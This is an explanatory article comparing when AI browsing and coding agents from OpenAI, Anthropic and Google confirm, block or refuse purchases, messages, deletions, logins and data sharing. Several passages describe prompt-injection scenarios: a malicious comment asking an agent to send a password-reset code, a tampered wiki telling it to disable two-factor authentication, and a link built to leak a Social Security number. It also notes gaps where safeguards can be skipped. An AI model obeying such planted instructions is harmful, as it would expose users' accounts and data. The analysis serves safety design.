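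AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. A malicious web page might still persuade the agent to choose the worst pair of shoes that the user's conditions allow. But the page shouldn't be able to make the agent pay $500 for them or buy from a shop the user hasn't approved, because the other companies involved would reject the order. This protection depends on the user's conditions. If they allow any item up to $1,000 from any shop, an attacker could make the agent spend up to $1,000.

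Some requests are also hard to express as conditions. Another of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Code can check the price and the number of tickets, but none of AP2's standard conditions covers closeness to a stage. If a shop isn't sure it can meet a request, it can require the user to come back and confirm the actual order.

An open mandate can also remain valid after the user no longer wants the purchase. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that will let the agent finish the task, and an example mandate in its documentation, for a pair of trainers, lasts an hour. But someone waiting for a price drop may need a mandate that lasts weeks. They could buy the trainers elsewhere in the meantime, forget about the mandate and end up with two pairs.

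### Approving the final order

OpenAI's own payment systems ask for approval later, when there is an order to review. Its Instant Checkout feature, launched in September 2025, used the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI had developed with the payments company Stripe and made freely available to other businesses, as described in Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025). The protocol lets a user who is present buy from a shop without leaving the chat, which is a different problem from the one AP2's advance approvals address.

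In ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, the user clicks "Buy" and confirms the order, shipping and payment details, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s ‘Instant Checkout’ Lets Users Shop Via ChatGPT*. Stripe then issues a payment token limited to one merchant and one cart total, and ChatGPT passes it to the merchant. ChatGPT never receives the card number. OpenAI (2025) announced in December that users could fill an Instacart basket and pay for it through this checkout.

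ChatGPT Wallet goes further by letting the agent shop on other companies' websites. OpenAI introduced it on November 13, 2026, for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US, and describes it in *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. A user saves a card once and asks their "dot", OpenAI's name for the agent, to buy a sweater or book a hotel. Before the dot pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a check such as Face ID or Touch ID.

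The user therefore doesn't have to be at the computer while the agent shops, but does have to respond before it pays. This interruption lets them check the actual item and total before payment, whereas an AP2 user who has approved a price cap may not see these until afterwards.

The biometric check should also mean that confirmation of a payment no longer depends on the model asking for it, as it did with Operator, because a model can't supply a user's face or fingerprint. If Wallet releases a card only after the check, as OpenAI's description implies, neither an agent's mistake nor a prompt injection can bypass it. The agent may still be able to avoid the check by paying with a card the user has already saved with a shop, because that payment might not go through Wallet.

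### Refunds and the case for strict rules

Google's sample instructions require confirmation for "any purchase", with no exception for small or refundable ones. Reversibility alone doesn't explain why developers are so strict about money, because many purchases are easier to undo than a deleted file. Shops often accept returns, and ChatGPT Wallet users keep their card's protections for qualifying disputes.

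One practical reason is that payments are easy to write rules for. A program can compare a price with a limit more easily than it can check whether an email is tactless. Most purchases also have an obvious final step, such as a "Place order" button, where an agent can stop. These features aren't completely reliable. Operator got the price of the eggs wrong, and a free trial may cost nothing on the day the agent signs up and $30 a month later.

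Liability is another reason to require confirmation, although it is not fully settled. The rules on who pays for a mistake in an ordinary online purchase assume that a person placed the order. AP2's documentation raises the question of who is accountable when an agent makes a mistake, which could include the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the payment companies. Signed mandates can provide evidence of what the user approved, but AP2 leaves it to others to handle disputes. A recorded confirmation is useful to all of these companies because it makes an agent's purchase look more like a person's.

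Users also can't always rely on refunds. Groceries usually can't be returned, and some flights are non-refundable. The user also has to notice the purchase before they can seek a refund, and Fowler noticed his only because his card company alerted him. He might have struggled to convince the company that the payment was unauthorised, because he had logged the agent in to the account himself.

Reversibility helps explain why OpenAI treated purchases and transfers differently. A buyer can usually dispute a card payment, but a transfer goes straight to another account, whose owner may refuse to return the money. AP2's developers have followed a similar order, starting with cards and planning to add real-time bank transfers later.

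Anthropic's 2026 prohibition is harder to justify on these grounds, since it applies equally to buying a returnable pair of shoes and making a bank transfer. The risk of prompt injection and the uncertainty about liability are better arguments for it. In many cases the prohibition is also only a small inconvenience, because Claude can still compare the shoes and the user only has to complete the checkout. It is a much bigger inconvenience for someone who will be asleep when concert tickets go on sale and wants an agent to buy them immediately.

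## Sending messages and deleting or changing data

Developers mostly agree about confirmation for messages but differ on deletion. OpenAI and Google want an agent to ask the user before it sends an email. ChatGPT must also ask before deleting data, while Claude in Chrome must refuse if the deletion is permanent. Google's sample instructions don't mention deletion.

OpenAI has published confirmation rules for two generations of products. The older rules are in the system card for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that is no longer available, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, as of September 2026, covers a newer feature that lets ChatGPT operate a website through functions the site provides, as well as by clicking and typing. The same confirmation requirements apply to ChatGPT's other browser tasks.

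| Product and date | Emails and chat messages | Public posts | Sharing files or changing access | Deletion | Editing and overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Confirm | Not named | Confirm | Not named | Not named |
| ChatGPT site tools, September 2026 | Confirm | Not named | Confirm | Confirm | Not named |
| Claude in Chrome, August 2026 | Not named | Not named | Confirm | Refuse, if permanent | Refuse for system files |
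| Gemini sample instructions, October 2026 | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm | Not named | Confirm for sensitive records |
| Gemini built-in policies, October 2026 | Confirm or refuse | Not named | Confirm or refuse | Confirm or refuse | Confirm or refuse |

The last row is vague because Google says these policies restrict or regulate the actions but doesn't specify when its safety system will ask for confirmation and when it will block them.

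### Emails, chat messages and posts

An agent shouldn't send a message that nobody asked for, even if the message might help. In OpenAI's example, a user is having difficulties with a colleague. The assistant can suggest ways to approach the colleague, but it should "in no circumstances" message the colleague on its own.

When the user has asked for a message, the usual rule is that the agent writes it and asks the user to confirm before sending it. In Google's sample instructions, the agent stops just before clicking "Post", as it would before a payment, so that the user can read the text.

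Google's built-in policy on communications also restricts an agent from sending drafts "autonomously", which makes sense because a saved draft is often one the user has decided not to send yet. The agent may still write drafts, and Google's sample request to it is "Prepare a draft but do not send."

This rule depends on writing and sending being separate steps, and in some software they aren't. Google's typing action has an option to press Enter after the text. In a web form that may move to the next step, but in many chat apps it sends the message. An agent that asks for confirmation only before clicking "Send" could therefore send a chat message without asking.

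In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 99.9% of "high-stakes communications", compared with 91.0% of all actions that required confirmation. OpenAI doesn't define "high-stakes" or give a figure for ordinary emails, so it's unclear how often the agent would have sent a routine reply without asking. At launch, OpenAI also required users to keep watching while the agent worked in a logged-in email account.

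OpenAI states the rule differently for different current ChatGPT products. For site tools, it lists "sending messages on your behalf" among the actions that need confirmation. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* covers a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers and can keep working after the user has left. In this browser, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm actions that could be hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. OpenAI suggests using the browser to request quotes from businesses. Such a request is a message, so it would need confirmation under the first rule. It might not under the second, because it doesn't commit the user to anything, though the user can't take it back.

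Anthropic's position on messages is less clear. During the 2025 pilot of its Chrome extension, Claude asked before publishing anything. In the August 2026 guide, Anthropic lists sending messages neither as a prohibited action nor as one that always needs explicit permission. Claude's behavior then depends on the permission mode. If the user has chosen to skip all approvals, Claude can send a message without asking. In the automatic mode, Claude reviews its own actions for safety, and Anthropic advises users to "stay close" when the work involves "messages sent as you". According to the extension's November 2026 product page, Claude waits before doing anything the user can't undo, which ought to include sending an email.

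Only Google's sample instructions mention public posts. The other developers may consider a post a kind of message, but the risks differ somewhat. A post is easier to reverse, because a user can delete it but can't delete an email from someone else's inbox. However, a mistaken post can reach thousands of people before the user notices it, rather than the one person an email may reach.

### Shared files and access

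Sharing a file resembles sending a message because the user can withdraw access later but can't retrieve a copy that someone has already made. Under Google's sample instructions, an agent has to ask before sharing files or data with any third party, moving the user's data between systems, or downloading a file from the web. Read literally, this means an agent needs confirmation even to move holiday photos between the user's own cloud accounts, though nobody else will see them.

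Changing who has access is one of the few actions that OpenAI and Anthropic treat alike. Anthropic requires explicit permission before Claude modifies permission settings, whatever mode the user has chosen, and OpenAI requires confirmation before ChatGPT changes account permissions. In OpenAI's tests, the earlier ChatGPT agent asked every time before editing permissions, such as those on documents in cloud storage.

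A user who gives a general instruction to make changes hasn't necessarily approved each one. In an example from OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki. An attacker has altered the page to include steps that disable two-factor authentication and give administrator rights to outside accounts. Under the spec, the assistant should list the suspicious steps and ask the user to confirm them before it changes anything, because the user probably expected the page to contain the IT department's instructions.

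### Deleting, overwriting and bulk editing

Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from making permanent deletions, such as emptying the trash or deleting emails, files or messages. Claude should probably also refuse to use the ordinary delete button in an email program, since Anthropic lists deleting emails as permanent. The wording leaves some doubt, because that button usually moves a message to the trash, where it stays for a while. This prohibition inconveniences users less than the one on purchases, because Claude can still find the files and the user can empty the trash in a few seconds.

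Google's sample instructions list categories of actions that need confirmation, and the agent "MUST" carry out all other actions without asking. Deletion isn't on the list, except where it would modify something like a medical or financial record. An agent that followed the categories literally would delete a folder of family photos without asking, although it would ask before downloading the same folder. A model might still stop before deleting the photos, because Google also describes confirmation as coming before a "final, irreversible action".

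Google's built-in policy on data modification covers deletion, as well as file changes and sharing. Developers can switch it off, as Google's sample code does for an agent with the task "Clean up the local folder by archiving old logs." Constant confirmations would be a nuisance here, since the user can take a log back out of an archive. However, the setting switches off the policy for the whole category, so if the agent misunderstood the task and deleted the logs, the policy that might have stopped it would not apply.

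Developers give much less guidance on overwriting data, although it can destroy just as much. OpenAI suggests using site tools to edit documents and shared whiteboards, and points out that the user can review the changes as they happen. It also suggests using the cloud browser to reconcile invoices and update records in accounting software. The user may be away while the agent does this. A wrong date is easy to correct on one invoice but not on 400, especially if the agent kept no record of the old dates. None of the rules in the table depends on how many items an action will affect.

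An agent can also overwrite something by accident when it clears a field before typing. Google's sample code for typing selects and deletes everything in the current field before entering the new text. This is sensible in a search box, but in an online document on a Mac, the same keystrokes would normally select and delete the entire document. The user could probably undo the change, but only after noticing it, and the sample instructions wouldn't have required the agent to ask first.

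### Why the clean-up example archives instead of deleting

OpenAI's example of the untidy inbox combines two actions that need different treatment. The user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from "newsletters I don't read" and to delete "old promotional emails from the last 6 months".

For the first request, an agent can't see which newsletters the user reads, so the compliant assistant looks for ones the user hasn't opened in months. This is a reasonable guess, but it can be wrong because some people read newsletters in a preview pane, and others keep one they never open because it occasionally contains a discount code. The assistant therefore shows the user the list before it unsubscribes from anything. A list of 30 names takes a minute to check, and the user will recognise any that should stay.

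Unsubscribing is also awkward to undo. The user would have to notice that a newsletter had stopped coming and sign up again on the sender's website, and they wouldn't receive the issues they had missed. OpenAI prefers changes that the agent itself can reverse, and the agent can't reverse this one. It could have filtered the newsletters into a folder instead, but the senders would have kept sending them, which isn't what the user wanted.

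The assistant suggests archiving the promotional emails. The request is ambiguous, since "old" emails "from the last 6 months" could mean those that arrived during that period or before it. The agent may also wrongly count an airline voucher, or a receipt with an advertisement at the bottom, as promotional. The user can recover archived emails after any of these mistakes.

Making deletion safe by asking the user first would be much harder. If an inbox contained 3,000 promotional emails, the user would almost certainly approve a list of them without reading to the end. The prompt "Delete 3,000 emails?" would be quick to read but wouldn't show the voucher. If the agent changes the action instead, the user doesn't need to review the emails.

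The assistant still has to ask, "Sound good, or do you want me to handle anything differently?", because it is proposing something other than what the user requested. Archiving would not help someone who wanted to free up storage space, and an agent that archived the messages without saying so and reported the job as done would have misled them. The user can reply that they do want the messages deleted. If the original request had been to "get the promotions out of my inbox", archiving would have done that, and the agent would have had little reason to ask.

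OpenAI marks an answer as a violation if the assistant starts bulk changes without showing what they will affect or asking about "borderline cases". The phrase suggests that the assistant needs approval only for the messages it isn't sure about.

Current products would handle the request differently. Claude in Chrome could archive the promotions but would have to refuse to delete them permanently. ChatGPT's rules for site tools would require it to ask before deleting them, but they don't mention archiving.

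### What coding agents do by default

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work on a programmer's files and run commands on the programmer's computer. They can delete a file, change a database, or deploy a program, which means putting a new version into use. Most programmers keep the history of their work in Git, a system that lets them recover earlier versions, and "push" their changes to a copy they share with colleagues. A force push can discard a colleague's work because it replaces part of the shared history instead of adding to it, as an ordinary push does.

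When Anthropic introduced an automatic mode for Claude Code, the tool still asked for approval by default before every file write and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Permission modes* described the automatic mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user, as the usual starting point in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. The older behaviour is still available as Manual mode.

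OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, describes Codex's sandbox, a boundary enforced by the computer's operating system. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project's folder without asking, but it has to ask before it edits anything outside the folder or uses the network.

| Action | Claude Code, automatic mode, November 2026 | Codex, default settings, June 2026 |
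|---|---|---|
| Editing a project file | Proceed | Proceed |
| Deleting a project file | Block, if it predates the session and nobody could recover it | Proceed |
| Changing a live database | Block | Confirm, if it needs the network |
| Force push | Block | Confirm, because it needs the network |
| Deploying to real users | Block | Confirm, if it needs the network |

"Block" in the table falls between confirmation and refusal. Claude Code stops the action without asking the user first, and Claude may look for another method. The user can then approve the blocked action from a list or tell Claude in the conversation that it may go ahead.

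Codex and Claude Code restrict different actions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says everyday low-risk actions should be frictionless and higher-risk ones should stop for review, but the sandbox uses an action's location as a proxy for its risk. Codex can therefore delete a week of unsaved work inside the project without asking, but must ask before it uses a command to fetch a harmless web page. Anthropic instructs Claude Code's reviewer to block irreversible destruction and allow read-only web requests.

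OpenAI reduces the danger of deletion in Codex by making it reversible. Codex recommends its default settings only for folders under version control, and suggests read-only access for other folders. It also makes the hidden folder that contains Git's history read-only, so inside the sandbox the agent can delete a file but not the history needed to restore it. This protects only work already committed to that history, so OpenAI advises users to commit often and to start with no uncommitted changes.

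A force push, a deployment and a change to a remote database all need network access, so a single rule requiring approval for network access covers all three. But if a user enables network access to install software, Codex can also do these things without asking. OpenAI also requires approval, whatever the network setting, for any tool from an outside service whose description labels it as destructive, even if the description also labels it as read-only. A tool that deletes records but lacks the destructive label may not trigger this rule.

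Anthropic's rules are far more detailed, and many of them depend on who created what Claude would delete. Claude may delete the exact jobs it started earlier in the session, but it may not irreversibly destroy files that already existed, or tear down a database that it didn't create and the user didn't name. Who created something is a fairly good test of whether the user will miss it, since an agent's own temporary files rarely matter to anyone else. Before running a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code also checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewing model.

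Some rules concern how precisely a command identifies its target. The reviewer blocks a forced deletion if the command contains only a placeholder for the folder's name and the conversation doesn't show what the placeholder stands for. Claude can try again with the full name written out. The reviewer also blocks deleting files from a shared temporary folder by pattern or age, because the pattern may match files that belong to another program.

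A coding agent can trigger a deployment by posting a comment, because some teams have programs that watch their discussions and deploy the code when someone writes "/deploy". Claude Code blocks comments of this kind by default. A rule that treated them only as messages to colleagues would overlook the deployment, which is their main effect.

Ordinary pushes need no approval in automatic mode, even to a project's main branch, although the reviewer still checks their contents. In projects that deploy automatically whenever the main branch changes, a permitted push could put new code into use unless the reviewer recognised it as a deployment.

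Claude Code has a separate safeguard for the most damaging deletions, such as a command to erase the user's home folder. It asks the user to confirm these even in the mode that skips nearly every other check. In that mode and in automatic mode, Claude Code denies the command if nobody answers the question in the terminal within two minutes. Users of the mode that skips checks can turn the question off with the setting `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. The safeguard recognises only two deletion commands, `rm` and `rmdir`, and Anthropic warns that it can miss some uses of those.

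Mode names can also be misleading. In `acceptEdits` mode, Claude Code edits files and runs several common file commands, including `rm`, without asking. A user who thinks they have agreed only to edits has also agreed to deletions inside the project.

### Rules stated only in the conversation

Users often type their own limits, such as "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying". In automatic mode, Anthropic's reviewing model treats these as reasons to block an action it would otherwise allow. A limit lasts until the user lifts it, even if Claude decides that the user's condition has been met.

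Anthropic requires more specific wording to lift a limit than to set one. A user can block a push by saying "don't push", but "you can force-push" doesn't permit a force push unless the user also names the branch. The approval normally covers only that one action.

However, the reviewer finds these limits by rereading the conversation each time it checks an action, because Claude Code doesn't store them as rules. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Claude Code compacts it by shortening the earlier parts. If that removes the message containing the limit, the reviewer no longer has it. The risk is greatest in long sessions, when the user is most likely to have stopped watching and to be relying on an instruction given hours earlier.

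ChatGPT has a similar problem in very long conversations. OpenAI's Model Spec says that ChatGPT drops some of the history, prioritizing the newest and most relevant messages, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. An instruction such as "show me before you delete anything" may therefore disappear without the user or the model noticing. Training the model to be more obedient wouldn't help, because it can no longer see the instruction. The written scope record that OpenAI proposes would help if the platform kept it outside the conversation and checked each action against it.

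For a "hard guarantee", Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the user writes in a settings file. Claude Code applies deny rules in every mode, and compaction doesn't affect them. They are cruder than an instruction in the conversation because they match the text of a command. A rule against `git push` works well, but no rule can express "don't delete anything I might still need". When a feature called Code Mode is on, Claude can also run commands in forms that the rules don't match, and an add-on the user has installed can approve some actions that a rule would otherwise deny.

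## Passwords, personal data, new accounts and legal terms

When a task requires a login, OpenAI has the user enter the password, while Google's sample instructions let the agent log in once the user agrees. Anthropic has published two different rules on whether Claude may enter sensitive information. The developers also differ on new accounts, legal terms and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles and checkboxes websites use to block bots.

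| Action | ChatGPT cloud browser, second half of 2026 | Claude in Chrome, August 2026 | Gemini sample instructions, October 2026 | Gemini built-in policies, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a password | Takeover | Confirm or refuse | Confirm | Not named |
| Disclosing personal data | Not named | Confirm; refuse for card and ID data | Confirm | Confirm or refuse |
| Giving other software access | Not named | Confirm | Not named | Not named |
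| Creating an account | Confirm | Refuse | Not named | Confirm or refuse |
| Accepting legal terms | Confirm | Not named | Unclear | Confirm or refuse |
| Accepting a cookie banner | Not named | Not named | Unclear | Takeover |
| Solving a CAPTCHA | Takeover, if ChatGPT gets stuck | Refuse | Unclear | Not named |

The ChatGPT entries for new accounts and legal terms are based on the cloud browser's general rule that commitments need confirmation. "Unclear" means that a developer could reasonably read the rule in more than one way.

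### Why users type their own passwords

The main problem with passwords is that an agent normally has to know a password to type it, and a confirmation doesn't solve this. If the user puts the password in the conversation, the model can read it for the rest of the task, and a prompt injection could lead the model to send it to an attacker. The password also stays in the chat history. In a takeover, the user enters the password on the website without the model seeing it.

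When ChatGPT agent reached a login page, it paused and asked the user to take control. According to OpenAI, the system captured no screenshots while the user was in control, so the model didn't see what the user typed. Once the user handed the browser back, the model could again see whatever was on the screen, such as an inbox or a bank balance. The browser also kept its cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor, so the agent could still be logged in when it started its next task.

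OpenAI was stricter when it launched the cloud browser in July 2026. It didn't let the browser accept credentials, use a password manager or sign in to any site, and a task that required a login stopped. Notebookcheck noted that OpenAI reversed this rule shortly afterwards.

ChatGPT now pauses at a supported login page and shows the user a secure form. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing. The user can also inspect the web address and a preview of the form. OpenAI says the username and password go directly to the remote browser, where the model can't see them, and that ChatGPT doesn't store them.

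Takeover protects the user's password, but once the user signs in, ChatGPT can use the account for later tasks until the login expires. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks a logged-in agent to check their calendar and email and find a restaurant for a group dinner. While researching restaurants, the agent encounters a malicious comment that tells it to find a password reset code in the user's Gmail and send it to another website. The code could let the attacker set a new password without knowing the old one.

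When ChatGPT agent launched, OpenAI tried to limit this risk with Watch Mode, which paused the agent in an email or bank account if the user became inactive or left the conversation. The cloud browser is meant to keep working after the user leaves, so there may be nobody watching when it reads a malicious comment. ChatGPT should still ask before a consequential action, but reading an email probably doesn't count as one, so the safeguards would have to stop the agent when it tried to send the code.

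Takeover can also fail for technical reasons. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer couldn't get the cloud browser to work at all in Safari on a Mac. Sometimes it asked the reviewer to take over, but the interface had frozen or the login panel didn't appear. A simple login worked on an iPhone. This is one person's experience of a new feature, but users who can't log in through the browser might paste their password into the chat, which OpenAI tells them never to do.

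A password manager can fill in a login so that no one has to type the password or reveal it to the agent. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes an integration with 1Password that works this way. The user's passwords and one-time codes never enter Claude's context, the material the model can read. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet similarly supplies a substitute payment credential and hides the real card details from the agent.

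Google gives developers less protection to start from. Its sample instructions require confirmation before the agent accesses passwords saved in Chrome, but they don't require the passwords to stay hidden from the model afterwards. Google does show developers how to add a takeover function, `yield_to_user`, but the accompanying sample request includes "If you need a second factor authentication code, ask me." A user who replied with the code in the chat would reveal it to the model.

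### Personal data in forms

An agent can't book a doctor's appointment without the patient's name and date of birth. Barring the model from seeing such personal data would prevent many useful tasks, so confirmation is a more practical safeguard here than takeover.

Under Anthropic's guide, Claude must get the user's explicit permission before entering potentially sensitive information into a website, even if the user has chosen to always allow Claude's actions on that site. Claude must not handle sensitive credit card or ID data, even with the user's permission.

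Anthropic's safety page is less consistent. It gives entering sensitive information as an example of an action that Claude asks the user to confirm, but it also lists "Inputting sensitive data" among the things Claude is prohibited from doing. The prohibition may cover only card and ID data, in which case Claude would ask before entering a home address and refuse to enter a passport number. Users would have to compare two help pages to work that out.

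Google and Anthropic also place the confirmation at different points. An agent following Google's sample instructions fills in the form and asks before clicking "Submit", while Claude has to ask before it types sensitive information. Google's approach lets the user review exactly what the agent will submit. Anthropic's is safer on websites that transmit the contents of a form as the visitor types, because those sites receive the data before the agent clicks "Submit".

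Neither approach controls what the agent sees. Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it is using, and anything visible in them becomes part of the conversation. If a bank statement is open in one of those tabs, Anthropic receives an image of it even if Claude enters nothing into a form. Anthropic therefore recommends a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts.

### A link that discloses a Social Security number

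An agent can also disclose personal data by opening a link that contains it. In the Model Spec's tax-credit example, a "verification" link has placeholders for the user's income and Social Security number, and OpenAI (2025) marks filling them in and opening the link as a violation.

When a browser opens a link, it normally sends the website's server the path and everything after it in the address. If the address contains a Social Security number, the server can record it before sending anything back, so the disclosure may be complete before the page appears. For the agent, this is the same kind of action as opening a search result, which it may do dozens of times in a task.

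A rule tied to particular buttons would therefore not cover the tax-credit link. Google's sample instructions give "Send", "Submit", "Confirm Purchase" and "Share" as examples of final steps, and the link involves none of them. Google's separate rule about revealing Social Security numbers and similar identifiers should apply, because it depends on the data and not on the button, but the model has to detect that the link's address contains the number.

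Anthropic's rule about "inputting" information into websites applies less clearly here, because the agent doesn't type anything into a page. In automatic mode, Claude also checks each action for data exfiltration (the unauthorised transfer of data to somebody else), and that check is better suited to catching the link.

OpenAI tells the model to consider whether a website is asking for information that the task doesn't require. The user in the example only wants to know whether they qualify for the credit, so the agent doesn't need the Social Security number. The agent that OpenAI marks as compliant keeps searching, tells the user that they probably qualify based on their income, and directs them to official tax resources.

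The compliant agent also doesn't ask whether it should open the link. Asking would probably have worked badly, because someone who wants to know about a tax credit might gladly approve an instant check. Finding a safer source gives the user what they wanted without relying on them to recognise a suspicious website.

Software can also restrict some of these requests. When ChatGPT agent launched, OpenAI limited its terminal to GET requests, the usual way to fetch something from the web, and allowed them only for images and certain datasets. Allowing only GET requests wouldn't have blocked the tax-credit link, because opening a link is a GET request. Limiting what the agent could download was more useful, though even an image's address can contain a Social Security number.

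### Eight tests of accidental sharing

OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT agent would share sensitive data by mistake, for example by typing personal information into an online form when the user didn't expect it to. Testers manually tried eight tasks with a high risk of this, and the agent passed all eight, either by keeping the data private or by asking the user before sharing it. OpenAI doesn't say how often the agent did each.

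Eight tests are too few to show that a problem is rare, though they can reveal a very common one. An agent that wrongly shared data in one out of ten such tasks would still have a 43% chance of passing all eight (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). At 95% confidence, eight passes rule out only failure rates above about 31%. OpenAI would have needed roughly 300 passes in a row to show a failure rate below 1%.

These calculations also assume that the eight tasks were a random sample of risky tasks. But the testers chose them, so the agent might do better or worse on tasks they didn't think of. Because the chosen tasks were especially risky, the agent probably failed less often across everything people asked it to do than on tasks like these.

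The model passed all eight manual tests, but these covered only accidents. In a separate evaluation, testers used prompt injections to try to make the agent leak data already in the conversation, and it resisted in 78% of cases. The model's training alone therefore left a substantial risk.

### Authorisations and security settings

Many websites let a user give another program access to an account by clicking "Allow". A scheduling app might ask to read the user's email. The user doesn't have to share a password, but the app may keep its access for months after the agent finishes the task. Anthropic treats granting this access like changing permission settings, so Claude needs explicit permission to do it in every mode.

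It's unclear how this works in the mode that skips all approvals, since Anthropic also says Claude doesn't pause to ask in that mode. Claude may make an exception for these actions, or it may rely on permission the user gave in the original request.

Security settings raise a further problem when the agent is following someone else's instructions, as in the Model Spec's example of a compromised company wiki. OpenAI normally wants the model to treat a web page's contents as information, not instructions, but users can give a page authority by asking the assistant to follow it, as the user in that example does.

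OpenAI still expects the model to use judgement about instructions it finds this way:

- It ignores them if they are clearly unrelated to the task.
- It follows them if the user clearly intended them and the risk is low.
- It asks if the user might have intended them but they could have serious side effects.
- Otherwise it makes its best guess and tells the user clearly about the uncertainty.

One of the steps the attacker added to the wiki is disabling two-factor authentication. The assistant should ask the user before doing this, because a page of security procedures might plausibly discuss it but the consequences could be severe. An assistant that follows the guidance names the dangerous steps, explains that they contradict normal security practice, and warns that someone may have tampered with the page. This is much more useful than asking "Apply the new security settings?", which the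 user would almost certainly approve.

However, the user may not know what the IT department wants, and someone who trusts the wiki could confirm the steps without checking with a colleague. The example is also fairly easy for a model, because a security page that tells people to weaken their security looks suspicious. A model would find it harder to catch an attacker who added one plausible email address to a list of approved administrators.

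Anthropic's prohibited actions include "Completing instructions from emails or web content". Read literally, this means Claude in Chrome must refuse to follow even the wiki's legitimate steps. That would stop the attack, but it would also stop Claude from following an ordinary setup guide that the user had chosen. Anthropic probably means instructions that the user didn't ask Claude to follow, though it doesn't make that distinction in its list.

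### Creating accounts

Signing up for a website often means entering personal data, choosing a password, accepting legal terms and passing a CAPTCHA. This may be why Anthropic prohibits Claude from creating accounts, although it doesn't say so. The ban is simpler than deciding about each step separately, and it makes Claude less useful for creating fake accounts in bulk. The inconvenience is small for most people, since they can create the account themselves and then let Claude continue.

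Google's built-in policy restricts agents from registering accounts "autonomously", which suggests that they could do so with the user's approval. In the sample instructions, account creation appears only as an example of impersonation, such as setting up a fan account. An agent following these instructions would probably still stop during an ordinary sign-up, because it would have to accept the website's terms.

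### Google's forbidden actions that the user can confirm

Google's sample instructions are contradictory on legal terms and CAPTCHAs, as they are on cookie banners. The agent is "FORBIDDEN" from accepting terms of service, privacy policies and other agreements on the user's behalf, and it "MUST NEVER" solve or bypass a CAPTCHA, even if it can. Each prohibition is immediately followed by an instruction to ask the user to confirm "before performing these actions".

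There are at least three ways to read this:

- **Confirmation:** the agent may not act on its own initiative, but after a yes it accepts the terms or solves the CAPTCHA.
- **Takeover:** the agent tells the user what the website requires, and the user does it.
- **Refusal:** the agent never takes the step, and asks only whether it should continue with the rest of the task.

The wording mostly supports the reading that the agent needs the user's confirmation. Google puts these actions under the same heading as purchases and emails, and tells the agent to ask for "confirmation to proceed". It also uses "take over" in the same list, for obstacles the agent can't get past, so it could have used it here. On this reading, though, "never" means little, because the agent may solve any CAPTCHA once the user agrees.

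Takeover fits the words "never" and "on the user's behalf" better. Google's instruction to get the user's latest screen after a confirmation also fits takeover, since the user might have changed something on the page, but it isn't strong evidence because it applies to every confirmation. Refusal has the least support, because it would make the request for confirmation almost pointless.

In Google's separate table of built-in policies, the takeover rule for cookie banners also covers privacy prompts. The policy on terms of service and contracts only prevents the model from accepting them "autonomously", which could allow the agent to accept them after the user confirms. The table doesn't mention CAPTCHAs.

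Even the takeover rule may be difficult to apply, because none of the three labels that Google's safety system can give an action means that the user should take over. In Google's sample response, the agent proposes a click, and the safety system requires confirmation with the explanation "Must check check-box". If the user agrees, the sample code lets the agent click the box itself. A developer who wanted the user to click it would have to write that step separately, perhaps with the `yield_to_user` function.

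A developer could remove most of the ambiguity by rewriting the rule. For CAPTCHAs, it might read, "Do not solve these. Ask the user to complete the test, then continue."

The choice matters more for CAPTCHAs than for cookie banners, because a user can decide which cookies to accept but can't allow automated visits on behalf of a website's owner. Anthropic prohibits Claude from bypassing CAPTCHAs and makes users responsible for respecting any restrictions that websites place on automated access. When MacStories used the cloud browser, a person had to complete a CAPTCHA on a login page. That satisfies the test, but the website's owner may still object when the agent takes over on the next page.

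## How a product decides when to stop and ask

To follow a rule such as "confirm before sending", a product must decide whether the rule covers a particular click or command. The model can make that decision itself, or a separate safety service can check what the model proposes. Developers can also label tools in advance or write fixed rules into the surrounding software.

| What decides | What it examines | What it produces | Main weakness |
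|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The conversation, the screen and its instructions | A question to the user in place of an action | A web page that misleads the model may also stop it from asking |
| A safety service | Each action the model proposes | A label, such as "requires confirmation" | The developer's program has to act on the label |
| A tool label | Which tool the model has called | The same answer every time | One label covers both harmless and harmful uses of a tool |
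| A fixed rule | A web address, command or screen position | Allow, ask or block | It takes no account of the user's purpose |

A product can combine these methods. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation, ran automated monitors alongside it, and blocked it from certain websites associated with harmful or illicit activities.

### When the model asks

A model trained to ask, or instructed to by a developer, decides when to do so based on the request, the screen and the rest of the conversation. To ask, it writes a message to the user instead of making a tool call. This method can catch problems that nobody listed in advance, such as a supplier's changed bank details, but the model doesn't always ask when it should.

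The developer's program also has to recognise the message as a question. Google's sample program treats any reply without a tool call as the end of the task. It prints "Agent finished:" and the model's text, then closes the browser. But Google's sample instructions tell the model to write its "final response" when it needs confirmation. If a developer combined the two unchanged, the agent would fill in a form, ask whether to submit it, and lose the form before the user could answer. This would be harmless, but the agent could never finish a task that needed this kind of confirmation.

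One of OpenAI's examples for developers ends the run when the model replies with a message. In a companion guide, OpenAI tells them to show the user any clarifying question before continuing, so developers have to keep the session open.

### One Gemini click, from label to acknowledgement

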